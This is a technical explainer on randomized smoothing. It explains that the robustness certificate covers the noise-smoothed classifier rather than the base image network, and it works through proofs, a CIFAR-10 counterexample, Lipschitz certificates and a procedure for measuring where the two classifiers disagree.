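# What a randomized smoothing certificate covers: the smoothed classifier, not the base network

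## The base network, the smoothed classifier and the certificate

Randomized smoothing is a method for building classifiers whose predictions provably stay the same when an adversary changes the input slightly. It uses an ordinary trained network, usually an image classifier, to make a second classifier, which adds random noise to the input many times, runs the network on every noisy copy, and returns the most frequent answer. The proof of robustness applies to this second classifier, not to the original network. Because the two share all their weights, readers and engineers can easily mistake a statement about one for a statement about the other.

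### Adversarial perturbations and certificates

Image networks that do well on ordinary photographs often fail on deliberately altered ones. An adversarial perturbation is a small change δ to an input x that makes the classifier give x + δ a different class from x. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) cites the classic case of a small sticker on a stop sign that makes a self-driving car mistake the sign for a yield sign. Other perturbations spread over every pixel and are invisible to people.

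Most work on smoothing measures how small a perturbation is by its L2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each coordinate. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) illustrates the scale for images with pixel values rescaled to between 0 and 1. A perturbation of length 1.0 could change one pixel by the full 255 brightness steps, ten pixels by 80 steps each, or a thousand pixels by 8 steps each.

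A classifier is robust at x within radius r if it returns the same class at every point closer to x than r. A certificate is a proof of this for a particular input and radius. Cohen and colleagues point out that, for a defence without a certificate, the most anyone can report is that a specific attack found no adversarial perturbation, and that stronger attacks later broke many such defences. A certificate rules out every attack within the radius, including ones nobody has invented. It does not establish that the class is right, so a classifier can be certifiably robust at an image it misclassifies.

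The direct way to get a certificate is network verification, which proves that the network itself is robust by analysing its weights and layers. In 2019 Cohen and colleagues found no such method that worked on networks large enough for ImageNet, the standard benchmark of photographs in a thousand classes. Smoothing avoids this problem by certifying a different classifier.

### Three functions

Three functions are in play, and they are easy to run together.

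- The base network f takes one input and returns one class, with no noise added.
- The smoothed classifier g takes an input x and returns the class c for which the probability P(f(x + ε) = c) is largest. Here ε is Gaussian noise, independent in each coordinate, with mean zero and standard deviation σ (the noise level).
- The sampled vote takes an input x, draws n noisy copies of it, runs f on each and returns the class with the most votes, or abstains if the votes are too close.

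f(x) depends on a single point, while g(x) depends on how f classifies the whole space around x. Cohen and colleagues also give an equivalent definition of g, in which it returns the class whose region has the highest probability under a Gaussian centred at x. The point x itself has probability zero under that Gaussian, so changing f's answer at x alone would not change g(x). f and g coincide in special cases, such as two-class linear networks, but in general they can differ.

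The smoothed classifier g always gives the same class for the same image, because the probabilities in its definition are fixed numbers. For a neural network, nobody can compute those probabilities exactly, so nobody can evaluate g exactly. A machine runs the sampled vote instead, which is random and can give different answers on two runs with the same image.

Recent papers make the same distinction. *Position* (2025), which criticizes inferring model security from certified robustness, describes how the model is "re-construed" as a smoothed classifier, which is then certified. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes smoothing as replacing the deterministic classifier with a noise-averaged one.

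Some papers smooth the network's scores instead of its votes. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman et al., 2019) distinguishes a "hard" smoothed classifier, which counts classes as g does above, from a "soft" one, which averages the probability vectors that the network outputs on noisy copies of the input. The two can pick different classes, because a few very confident outputs weigh more in an average than in a count. The paper uses the soft version to design attacks and certifies the hard one.

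### The theorem

Take an input x. Let c_A be the class that f returns most often on noisy copies of x, and let p_A be the probability that it does so. Let p_B be the corresponding probability for the runner-up class. Cohen and colleagues prove that g(x + δ) = c_A for every perturbation δ with L2 length below

R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

R is the certified radius. Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian, so Φ(z) is the probability that a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z. Its inverse, Φ⁻¹, takes a probability and returns the corresponding z, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33. Sampling can only give bounds on p_A and p_B, but the formula still gives a valid radius with a lower bound in place of p_A and an upper bound in place of p_B.

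With two classes, p_B = 1 − p_A, so Φ⁻¹(p_B) = −Φ⁻¹(p_A) and the formula simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). People also use this form with more than two classes, because 1 − p_A is always an upper bound on p_B. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020) note in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* that implementations usually do this even when the accompanying paper states the guarantee with both probabilities. With this form, the radius is positive only if p_A is above one half. At σ = 0.5, a p_A of 0.9 gives a radius of 0.64 and a p_A of 0.99 gives 1.16.

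The theorem makes no assumptions about f, which can have any architecture, jump between classes over tiny distances, or even be random. It depends on f only through p_A and p_B, which describe f's behaviour on noisy copies of x, and it does not use the value f(x).

### Why the worst base network is a half-space

The two-class proof is short and explains where the formula comes from.

To prove that g(x + δ) = c_A for a fixed perturbation δ, one has to show that f returns c_A with probability above one half on noisy copies of x + δ. But all that is known about f is that it returns c_A with probability at least p_A on noisy copies of x. The proof therefore considers the worst case, which is the base network that returns c_A least often on noisy copies of x + δ among all those that meet this condition at x.

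The base network assigns a class to every point in the input space, and the region it labels c_A must hold a share p_A of the Gaussian cloud centred at x. An adversary who could design the network would want that region to hold as little as possible of the cloud centred at x + δ. To build it, the adversary would add points in order of the ratio of the shifted density to the original density, lowest first, until the region holds a share p_A of the original cloud. This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics, in which the same construction gives the most powerful test between two hypotheses.

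For two Gaussians with equal spread, the ratio grows exponentially in the direction of δ and stays constant at right angles to it. Adding points in order of increasing ratio therefore fills a half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to δ. The worst base network returns c_A in this half-space, on the side away from the perturbation, and the other class beyond the boundary.

The rest is one-dimensional. Only the component of the noise along δ matters, and that component is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. For the half-space to hold a share p_A of the original cloud, the boundary must lie at distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x. Moving the centre of the cloud by δ brings it closer to the boundary by the length of δ, so the worst-case probability of c_A at the new point is

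Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ).

The worst network's probability of returning c_A exceeds one half exactly when ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which is the theorem. For example, with σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, this probability is 0.61 for a perturbation of length 0.5. It falls to 0.5 at length 0.64 and to 0.37 at length 0.8, where g may have switched class.

The proof also shows that the formula cannot be improved without more information. For any perturbation longer than R, the half-space network is consistent with the observed p_A, and its smoothed version changes class under that perturbation. Earlier guarantees lacked this property. R is still only a lower bound on g's robustness, so a particular g may keep the same class well outside its certified radius. Cohen and colleagues construct a case in which g returns the same class everywhere, but the formula certifies a radius arbitrarily close to zero.

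With more than two classes, the argument uses one half-space for c_A, which contains as little of the shifted cloud as possible, and another for the rival, which contains as much as possible. An alternative proof by Salman and colleagues makes the factor of one half easier to see. For any class, Φ⁻¹ of its probability under noise changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance the input moves. In the worst case, this value falls at that rate for c_A and rises at that rate for the rival, so the gap between them closes at 2/σ per unit. The input must therefore move at least σ/2 times the initial gap, Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B), before the gap closes.

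### PREDICT and CERTIFY

Everything so far concerns g, which nobody can evaluate. Cohen and colleagues supply two procedures that connect g to something a computer can run. PREDICT is the sampled vote, with a rule for when to abstain:

1. Draw n noisy copies of x, run f on each and count the classes.
2. Find the two classes with the highest counts, n_A and n_B.
3. Test whether a fair coin could plausibly have produced a split as uneven as n_A against n_B.
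4. If the p-value of that test is at most α, return the leading class. Otherwise abstain.

If 100 copies divide between two classes and α is 0.001, the leading class needs at least 67 votes to avoid an abstention.

PREDICT is guaranteed, with probability at least 1 − α, to either abstain or return g(x). An error here means returning a class other than g(x), whatever the true label is. Cohen and colleagues ran PREDICT on ImageNet with 10,000 copies per image, using the top class over 100,000 copies as the reference for g(x). When PREDICT did not abstain, it returned g's class for practically every image, but that class was wrong for 30% of the images. The guarantee covers only the single input PREDICT receives and gives no radius around it.

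CERTIFY produces the radius:

1. Draw a small number of noisy copies (100 in the original experiments), run f on them and take the leading class as a guess at c_A.
2. Draw a much larger fresh set of n copies (100,000 in the original experiments) and count how often f returns the guessed class.
3. From that count compute a lower bound on p_A that holds with probability at least 1 − α.
4. If the lower bound is above one half, return the guessed class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(lower bound). Otherwise abstain.

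CERTIFY uses a separate first batch of votes to pick the class because a class can win partly by luck, and measuring its share on the same votes would tend to overestimate it. A wrong guess in step 1 does little harm because the guessed class will rarely get more than half of the fresh votes, so CERTIFY will usually abstain. Step 3 computes its bound with the Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses the exact binomial distribution.

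With probability at least 1 − α, if CERTIFY returns a class and a radius R, then the smoothed classifier g returns that class at every point within R of x. This guarantee does not cover the base network f or the PREDICT procedure. The failure probability α arises because p_A is estimated by sampling. If p_A is known, the theorem about g has no failure probability.

The certificate covers g, which PREDICT only estimates by taking a vote over a finite sample of noisy copies. Inside the certified radius, an adversary may be able to find a perturbation δ at which f returns c_A on only slightly more than half of the noisy copies. The value of g(x + δ) is still c_A, but the sampled votes split almost evenly, so PREDICT abstains most of the time. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a variant of the theorem could certify a smaller radius within which c_A keeps a margin over the other classes.

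### A worked example

With σ = 0.5, n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, the most favourable sample is one in which f returns the same class on all 100,000 noisy copies.

All n copies can agree even when p_A is less than 1. If p_A were p, they would all agree with probability pⁿ. This is less than α = 0.001 for any p below α^(1/n) = 0.001^(1/100,000) ≈ 0.99993, so that value is the lower bound on p_A. The radius is then R = 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.99993) ≈ 0.5 × 3.81 ≈ 1.9.

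This is also the largest radius any input can receive with these settings, however robust g really is. Even a million unanimous copies would raise the limit only to about 2.17. Because of this limit, at σ = 0.5 and with these values of n and α, Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier was correct and certified at radius 1.5 on 29% of test images, and at radius 2.0 on none. Slight disagreement among the copies also shrinks the radius considerably. If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies agree, the lower bound falls to about 0.989 and the radius to about 1.1. The amount of computation this sampling requires has become a research subject of its own. *RRISE* (2026) puts it at over 1,500 GPU-hours for certifying 50,000 ImageNet images.

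The radius certified from the same votes also depends on the theorem used. Lecuyer and colleagues gave the first guarantee for smoothing, using inequalities from differential privacy, a theory for limiting how much one record can shift the output of a randomized computation. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2018) obtained a stronger guarantee using Rényi divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Cohen and colleagues then found the tight radius. For the unanimous vote above, the three formulas give radii of about 0.29, 1.6 and 1.9.

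### Why the base network usually trains on noise

The theorem holds for any f, but for most choices of f it certifies very little. A certificate is useful only if f returns the right class on nearly all noisy copies of the input, and an ordinary network has not been trained to do that.

The noise is far larger than the perturbations it protects against. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 coordinates, so Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 per coordinate has a total L2 length of about 194, compared with the certified radius of 1.9 in the example. Noisy copies therefore lie far from the clean image, and a standard training set contains nothing like them. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) attributes the tendency of smoothed classifiers to perform poorly in practice to the base network's lack of robustness to Gaussian noise. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized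 Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) similarly notes that any base network can be used in theory, but certifying a nontrivial radius in practice requires a noise-aware one.

The usual remedy is noise-augmented training, which adds Gaussian noise to the images at each training step and trains f to predict the original labels. Cohen and colleagues justify this by showing that the ordinary training loss on noisy images approximately bounds the log-probability that f labels a noisy copy correctly, which is the quantity that matters. They also varied the training noise while keeping the smoothed classifier's σ at 0.5. Certified accuracy fell whenever the two levels differed, and too little training noise seemed to lower it more than too much.

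There are other ways to get a suitable f. Salman and colleagues trained it on noisy versions of images that they had perturbed to fool the smoothed classifier. This raised certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5 from 49% to 56% with the certification procedure unchanged. Standard adversarial training, which uses perturbations that fool f itself, gave noticeably worse certificates, so a base network that resists attacks well does not necessarily smooth well. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025), f consists of a denoiser, which removes noise from an image, followed by an ordinary classifier.

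All of these methods change f to improve g, but none of them gives f a certificate. Li and colleagues made this clear when they introduced stability training, their own version of training with noise. They wrote that the key component of their defence is the noise added at test time, and that "we do not claim stability training alone yields adversarial robustness."

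## What the certificate implies about each classifier

The certificate guarantees that the smoothed classifier g returns the same class at every point within distance R of x, but it does not guarantee what the base network f returns at any single input, including x. The certificate can be valid even if f returns a class other than the certified one at every point it covers.

### A counterexample on CIFAR-10

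CIFAR-10 is a benchmark of colour photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so it is a point in 3,072-dimensional space. For an image x and two classes A and B, suppose f returns B at every point within distance 2 of x and A everywhere else. A network could compute this f by summing the squared differences from x and comparing the sum with 4. The theorem applies to any f, including this one.

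Smoothing f with σ = 0.5 gives a classifier g whose answer at x depends on how often a noisy copy of x lands inside the ball where f returns B. The squared length of the noise is a sum of 3,072 terms that average 0.25 each, so it averages 768, and the length is close to √768 = σ√d ≈ 27.7. The standard deviation of the length is only about 0.35, so almost every noisy copy lies between 26.6 and 28.8 from x.

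The probability of noise shorter than 2 is easy to bound. The Gaussian density is highest at its centre, so the ball's probability is at most its volume times the density there. With r = 2 and d = 3,072, that product is

(r²/2σ²)^(d/2) / (d/2)! = 8^1536 / 1536! ≈ 10^1387 / 10^4229 = 10^−2842.

This overstates the probability by a factor of about e⁸, or 3,000, because the density falls by that factor between the centre of the ball and its edge, and in 3,072 dimensions nearly all of a ball's volume lies near the edge. Dividing by that factor gives about 3 × 10^−2846, which matches the exact value from the chi-squared distribution.

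CERTIFY draws 100,100 noisy copies in all, and the chance that any of them lands in the ball is about 3 × 10^−2841. f therefore returns A on every copy, and CERTIFY returns A with a radius of about 1.9, the largest these settings allow. The certificate is correct because g returns A everywhere, but f returns B throughout the certified ball.

More sampling would not expose the problem. Even with the exact value of p_A, 1 − 3 × 10^−2846, the formula would give a radius of about 57. The largest possible distance between two CIFAR-10 images, with pixel values between 0 and 1, is √3072 ≈ 55.4, so the certificate would cover every possible CIFAR-10 image even though f still returns B at x.

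The same change works for a whole test set. Any trained base network f can be altered to give wrong answers everywhere within distance 2 of each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Noise is most likely to land in a ball of this size when it is centred on the ball's centre, so all the balls together shift any vote share by at most 3 × 10^−2842. The altered f gets every test image wrong, yet CERTIFY would report the same certified accuracy as before. Certified accuracy therefore gives no lower bound on the accuracy of f. Training is not designed to produce networks like this, and how far real ones differ from g has to be measured.

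The certificate for g does not imply that f is robust near x, even if f and g agree at x. Suppose f returns A at x and returns B only within 0.01 of some point that is 0.05 away from x. The certificate is unchanged and f and g still agree at x, but f has an adversarial perturbation of length 0.05.

### Why changing the noise level does not help

Reducing σ would probe f closer to x, but it would also shrink the certified radius in proportion. With 100,000 unanimous votes the radius is 3.81σ, while the typical length of the noise is √3072 σ ≈ 55.4σ. Whatever σ is, the noisy copies are typically about 14.5 times as far from x as the largest radius they can certify. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the ratio is about 102. As Cohen and colleagues point out, a high-dimensional Gaussian has almost no mass near its centre, so the votes provide very little information about f near x.

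How much the certificate constrains f depends on the input dimension. A radius of 1.9 at σ = 0.5 means that p_A is at least 0.99993, so f returns other classes on at most 0.007% of the noise. In one dimension, the interval within 1.9 of x receives 99.986% of the noise, so f must return A on nearly all of that interval. Each added dimension lowers the share of noise that stays within 1.9 of x, and at about forty dimensions it drops below 0.007%. Beyond that, f can return B throughout the ball without affecting the certificate, and the images in all commonly used datasets have far more than forty dimensions.

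*Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues, 2022) defines a certificate of this kind as the worst case over every base classifier that responds to the noise in the same way as f. A network and its altered twin respond almost identically, so the certificate does not distinguish between them. The paper focuses on g, whose robustness the certificate underestimates because it does not account for how f's decision boundary curves. Ettedgui and colleagues tested three CIFAR-10 models trained with uniform noise by comparing the vote at the training noise radius with the vote at a slightly larger one. For nearly half of the correctly classified images, the vote share rose at the larger radius, which could not happen if the certificate were already the best possible.

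Their remedy is to query f with several noise distributions when certifying. With enough distributions, the certificate gets arbitrarily close to what they call the perfect certificate, which uses full information about f. Their general proof, however, needs exponentially more distributions as the dimension grows. Even the perfect certificate is a lower bound on the vote share of g's class within the ball, so this method gives stronger guarantees about g but none about f.

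### Robustness of f does not carry over to g

In the CIFAR-10 example, f returns B everywhere within distance 2 of x, so f is robust there, and a proof of this would be valid. The smoothed classifier g still returns A at x. The same image can therefore have two correct certificates, one showing that f returns B within radius 2 and the other showing that g returns A within radius 1.9.

f and g can also disagree within the certified radius in one dimension, where noise often lands near x. Cohen and colleagues' example of a certified radius far below g's true robustness shows this. In it, f returns −1 on an interval around zero and 1 outside it. If σ = 1 and the interval extends 0.4 to either side of zero, f returns −1 for about 31% of noisy copies of zero and 1 for the other 69%. g therefore returns 1 at zero, and it also returns 1 everywhere else. The certified radius at zero is 0.5, so the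 certified interval contains every point where f and g disagree.

### What the certificate does imply about f

The votes are f's own answers, so the certificate has to imply something about f. It implies a bound on averages. If f labels at least a share p_A of the noisy copies of x as A, then for every perturbation δ it labels at least a share

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ)

of the noisy copies of x + δ as A. This is the vote share of the half-space network, the worst case in the theorem's proof. For σ = 0.5 and 100,000 unanimous votes, the bound takes these values:

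| Length of δ | Least share of noisy copies of x + δ that f labels A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.99% |
| 0.5 | 99.8% |
| 1.0 | 96.5% |
| 1.5 | 79% |
| 1.9 | 50.5% |
| 2.5 | 12% |

One batch of votes at x is enough to compute the whole table, which has the same failure probability α as the certificate. The bound also holds beyond the certified radius, which is the distance at which the bound reaches one half.

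The second row guarantees that for any perturbation δ of length 0.5, f returns A on at least 99.8% of the noisy copies of x + δ. Those copies lie about 27.7 away from x + δ, and the guarantee does not identify which of them, up to 0.2%, may get another label. It also does not bound the fraction of the certified ball on which f returns A, and in the counterexample that fraction is zero. Changing f at any finite number of inputs does not change any figure in the table, so the table cannot determine what f returns at a given input.

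The average gives a guarantee about a single run of f only if fresh noise is added to x + δ and the adversary doesn't know that noise when choosing δ. Running f once on the noisy input then returns A with at least the probability in the table. This procedure is still randomized, since it is the sampled vote with one copy and no abstention. The guarantee doesn't cover running f on x + δ without added noise.

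Before randomized smoothing had provable guarantees, several researchers suggested using a network's robustness to random noise as a proxy for its robustness to adversarial perturbations. Cohen and colleagues distinguish smoothing from this work because smoothing's guarantee applies to a new classifier rather than the original network. The proxy may still be informative about trained networks, but the counterexample shows that robustness to random noise does not prove robustness to adversarial perturbations.

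### The linear exception

The certificate does describe the base network f when f is a two-class linear network. Such a network computes wᵀx + b and returns one class if the result is positive and the other if it is negative. Its decision boundary is the hyperplane where the result is zero.

Adding noise to the input changes the result to wᵀx + b + wᵀε. The last term is a weighted sum of independent Gaussians, so it is itself Gaussian, with mean zero and standard deviation σ‖w‖. The probability of a positive result is therefore

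Φ((wᵀx + b) / (σ‖w‖)).

This probability is above one half exactly when wᵀx + b is positive, which is also when f returns the positive class. So f and g agree at every point off the decision boundary, at any noise level.

The radius follows in one step. The leading class has probability p_A = Φ(|wᵀx + b| / (σ‖w‖)), and substituting this into R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A) gives

R = |wᵀx + b| / ‖w‖,

which is the distance from x to the hyperplane. The noise level cancels. Take w = (3, 4), b = −5 and x = (3, 4), for which the distance is 20/5 = 4. At σ = 2, p_A is 0.977 and R is 2 × 2 = 4. At σ = 4, p_A falls to 0.841 and R is 4 × 1 = 4. Moving x straight towards the hyperplane by slightly more than R changes the answer of both classifiers, so the certificate cannot be improved. (With a sampled lower bound in place of p_A, the radius comes out somewhat smaller.)

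The argument also covers some classifiers with more than two classes. Suppose the region that f labels A is convex, meaning that it contains the whole segment between any two of its points. If f labels more than half of the noisy copies of some point x′ as A, then f(x′) = A. Otherwise x′ would lie outside the region, and some hyperplane through x′ would have the entire region on one side. The Gaussian around x′ puts only half of its mass on that side, so f could label at most half of the noisy copies as A. The averaged bound keeps A's share above one half everywhere within σΦ⁻¹(p_A) of x, so f returns A throughout that ball. This applies to networks that pick the highest of several linear scores, because each of their class regions is convex.

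The condition that p_A exceeds one half is essential. Suppose f takes a one-dimensional input x and picks the class with the largest of three scores, −x, 0.4 and x. At x = 0.1, f picks the second class. With σ = 1, the three classes get about 31%, 31% and 38% of the votes, so g returns the third class, and the formula with both p_A and p_B certifies that answer within a radius of about 0.1. CERTIFY would abstain because its version of the formula requires p_A to exceed one half.

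There is no reason to expect a deep network's class regions to be convex. If an adversarial perturbation of f lies inside a ball that CERTIFY has correctly certified, then f's region for the certified class is not convex. In the CIFAR-10 example, the region labelled A is the whole space except for a hole, where f and g disagree.

R equals the distance to f's boundary when f is linear, which probably explains much of the confusion. The worst-case network in the proof is linear, so a drawing of the theorem shows x, a ball around it and a straight boundary just touching the ball. Readers can easily carry that picture over to a deep network. Even if f is roughly linear near x, this isn't justified, because the noisy samples f votes on lie about 27.7 from x and the approximation would have to hold at least that far out.

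### Certifying the base network itself

A certificate for f needs information about f near x that votes on distant noisy copies do not provide. Network verification gets this information from the weights. Cohen and colleagues divide the methods into exact ones, which determine whether any perturbation within a given radius changes the answer, and conservative ones, which either certify that none does or give no certificate. Some conservative methods compute, layer by layer, a set that contains every activation a perturbed input could produce. If A has the highest score at every point of the final set, f is certified. Because the sets are larger than necessary, these methods may fail to certify a network that is robust. In the 2019 survey, exact methods worked on networks of up to about 100,000 activations, and only when training had limited what those networks could express.

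The other route is a Lipschitz bound. A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving its input by a distance t never moves its output by more than Lt. Since f itself jumps from one class to another, the constant applies to the vector of class scores from which f picks the highest. Delattre, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing*, restate the resulting certificate, which goes back to work by Tsuzuku and colleagues in 2018. If the top score leads the runner-up by a margin M, f keeps its class within

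M / (√2 L).

The factor √2 appears because the margin is the difference between two scores, which can move in opposite directions. The certificate is deterministic and requires only one run of f.

The Lipschitz certificate gives the right answer about f in a version of the counterexample where the scores change gradually. Let the score for B be 1 at x and fall steadily to zero at distance 4, and let the score for A be one minus that. The scores cross at distance 2, so f is the same function as before. The Lipschitz constant is √2/4 and the margin at x is 1, so the certified radius is exactly 2, for class B. The smoothing certificate still gives a radius of 1.9 for class A. Even a network whose scores change this slowly can disagree with its smoothed version, because nearly all the noisy samples land well beyond distance 2, where f returns A. A Lipschitz certificate for f would guarantee that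 the two agree only if its radius covered nearly all the noisy samples, which in this example requires a radius of about 28 or more.

In practice, it is hard to find a small L that is provably large enough. Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a neural network is NP-hard. Multiplying the constants of the individual layers quickly gives a valid bound, but it can be far too large. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) reports a product of 9.7 billion for a ResNet-110, a standard image network, trained with noise of σ = 0.5. If the outputs are probabilities, the margin is at most 1, so the certified radius is below 10^−10. Searching for the steepest change in the outputs near test images gave an estimate of only 19, but that estimate cannot certify anything because the search may have missed a steeper direction.

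The product bound is much closer to the local estimate for networks designed to have small constants. LiResNet, an architecture from a 2023 paper by Hu and colleagues on deterministic certification for ImageNet, has a product bound of 6 and a local estimate of 4.8 under the same training noise. Training with noise lowers the local estimates, from 235 to 19 for the ResNet-110. This suggests that noise-augmented training makes f smoother near real images, but the product bound, which could prove it, is still in the billions.

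### Combining a Lipschitz bound with smoothing

The 2023 paper by Delattre, Araujo and colleagues certifies the smoothed classifier, but its results are easy to mistake for certificates of f because it uses a Lipschitz bound on the base network. The paper smooths scores instead of votes, since votes change abruptly and have no Lipschitz constant. Each smoothed score can change no faster than L, the Lipschitz constant of the corresponding unsmoothed score, because averaging never makes a function steeper. If the scores lie between 0 and 1, the smoothed score also can't change faster than 1/√(2πσ²), because Gaussian averaging limits the slope of any bounded function.

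The paper proves a bound at least as small as both:

L · erf(1 / (2√2 L σ)),

where erf is the error function, which rises from 0 to 1 as its argument grows from zero. The gain is largest when σ is chosen so that the two simple limits are equal. The new bound is then about 0.79L, and the certified radius for a given margin is about 26% larger.

In the paper's CIFAR-10 experiment, every certificate starts from the same network, built to have a Lipschitz constant of at most 5, and uses the formula M/(√2 L). The certificates differ in which classifier's margin M and which classifier's Lipschitz constant L they use. The table gives the share of test images that each certificate shows to be classified correctly and robustly.

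| Certificate | Classifier it covers | Radius 0.14 | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz bound alone | base network | 40% | 27% | 9% | 0.004 |
| Smoothing alone | smoothed classifier | 48% | 28% | 0% | 0.9 |
| Both combined | smoothed classifier | 53% | 39% | 14% | 0.9 |

Someone who deploys the base network can claim only 27%, not the 39% in the bottom row. Delattre and colleagues warn against taking the higher figures as proof that the randomized method is intrinsically better, given its randomness and the computation its sampling requires. Still, this is a favourable case for running f alone, because f has its own certificate. For an ordinary base network, the first row would be practically empty.

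For each image, the paper's main procedure, LVM-RS, draws a small first batch of noisy copies. It uses them to choose, from a set of candidates, the rule for turning scores into class weights that appears to give the largest radius. It then certifies the smoothed classifier that uses this rule. The procedure might choose a different rule at a perturbed image x + δ, which would define a different smoothed classifier. The certificate computed at x covers the classifier with the rule chosen at x, so anyone relying on it has to keep that rule fixed.

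The 2025 paper by Delattre and colleagues also uses the Lipschitz constant in the certified radius, but differently, and the radius again applies to the smoothed classifier. The experiments use local estimates of the constant where the theorem requires an upper bound, so the resulting radius is not proved for either classifier. Delattre and colleagues present the resulting accuracies as an approximation that helps explain why smoothed classifiers resist attacks better than their certificates guarantee.

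## Measuring how often the two classifiers disagree

The base network f and the smoothed classifier g could disagree on every test image and the certificate would still hold, so the only way to measure how often they disagree is to run both and count. Papers on smoothing usually report g's accuracy, but readers can infer little about the disagreement rate from it.

### How to count

The comparison needs labelled test images without added noise, preferably like those the system will receive in use. It has four steps:

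1. Run f once on each image and record its class.
2. Run PREDICT on the same image, at the noise level the certificate uses, and record its class or its abstention.
3. Where PREDICT abstains, run it again with ten times as many noisy copies.
4. Sort the images by whether f is right and whether g is right. Where both are wrong, note whether they return the same class.

Both runs need the same preprocessing. Cohen and colleagues add the noise to the original pixel values and standardize the image afterwards, in the first layer of the network. On ImageNet, standardizing divides each value by about 0.225. Noise of 0.5 added after that step would amount to 0.11 on the pixel scale, so the comparison would be with a different g.

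The number of copies determines how close a vote PREDICT can settle. In a two-way vote, the leading class needs 67% of the votes with 100 copies, about 55% with 1,000 and about 52% with 10,000. In Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet test at σ = 0.25, PREDICT abstained on 12%, 4% and 1% of images at these three sample sizes. Classifying one image took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies and 15 seconds with 10,000. Starting with 1,000 copies is reasonable because step 3 uses the larger number of copies only for close votes. Each repeat adds at most α to the chance of recording the wrong class for g.

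Abstentions should have their own rows in the table. g has an answer for these images too, but the sample was too small to determine it. Leaving them out would make g look more accurate than it is. When Cohen and colleagues went from 100 copies to 10,000, abstentions fell by 11 percentage points, of which 7 became wrong answers and only 4 became right ones.

The figures below are invented for illustration and describe a test on 1,000 images.

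| Outcome | Images |
|---|---|
| Both right | 640 |
| Only f right | 60 |
| Only g right | 40 |
| Both wrong, same class | 170 |
| Both wrong, different classes | 50 |
| PREDICT abstains, f right | 15 |
| PREDICT abstains, f wrong | 25 |

Here f classifies 715 images correctly and PREDICT classifies 680 correctly, so their accuracies differ by 3.5 points. But f and g return different classes on 60 + 40 + 50 = 150 images, or 15%, and the 40 abstentions could raise this to as much as 19%. With 1,000 images, the sampling error is about two points either way. The 50 images on which f and g make different mistakes are easy to overlook because they don't affect the difference in accuracy.

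### What published accuracies imply

Accuracies alone put loose limits on the disagreement rate. If f has accuracy a and g has accuracy b on the same images, they disagree on at least |a − b| of them. They agree wherever both are right, so they disagree on at most (1 − a) + (1 − b). For accuracies of 72% and 68%, the disagreement rate could be anywhere from 4% to 60%.

The next table gives the accuracy of Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifiers, counting abstentions as errors. The first row instead gives the median-class accuracy of ordinary networks without smoothing. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2020) reports these figures for the networks that Cohen and colleagues released. Their overall accuracy is probably slightly lower, because accuracy on the hardest classes is far below the median (the lowest on ImageNet is 14%).

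| Noise level | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 |
|---|---|---|
| No noise, no smoothing (median class) | 78% | 91% |
| σ = 0.12 | not reported | 83% |
| σ = 0.25 | 67% | 77% |
| σ = 0.5 | 57% | 66% |
| σ = 1.0 | 44% | 47% |

The ImageNet figures for g come from 500 images, so each is uncertain by about four percentage points. They also depend slightly on the procedure. At σ = 0.25, PREDICT with 10,000 noisy copies of each image classified 69% of images correctly and CERTIFY 67%, probably because PREDICT can return the leading class even when it lacks a majority.

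The 78% figure comes from a network trained without noisy images, while the 57% classifier uses a base network trained on them, so the drop from 78% to 57% does not measure how often f and g disagree. A deployer also needs the clean accuracy of the noise-trained network, which step 1 of the procedure provides.

### Smoothing erases thin and small regions

Some disagreement comes from the geometry of f's decision regions and would occur even if f were a perfect classifier. Suppose that there are two classes and that f returns B inside a slab, the space between two parallel hyperplanes, and A everywhere else. As in the half-space proof, only the component of the noise perpendicular to the boundaries matters. The share of copies inside is largest for a point midway between the hyperplanes. If the slab has width w, that share is

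2Φ(w/2σ) − 1.

The probability of B at the slab's center falls below one half when w/2σ is less than Φ⁻¹(0.75) ≈ 0.674, that is, when w is less than about 1.35σ. For a thinner slab, g returns A everywhere, including at points where f returns B. This is why the interval of width 0.8 in Cohen and colleagues' one-dimensional example, with σ = 1, disappears. Wider slabs remain but become thinner, so a slab of width 1.5σ shrinks to 0.93σ, and one of width 2σ to 1.87σ.

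A ball has to be much larger for g to return its class at any point, because noise in every direction carries copies out of it. A noisy copy of the ball's centre stays inside if the noise is shorter than the ball's radius r. The median length of the noise is very close to σ√d, the typical length in the CIFAR-10 counterexample. If r is smaller than the median, more than half of the copies leave the ball even when they start from its centre, and still more leave from any other starting point, so g never returns the ball's class.

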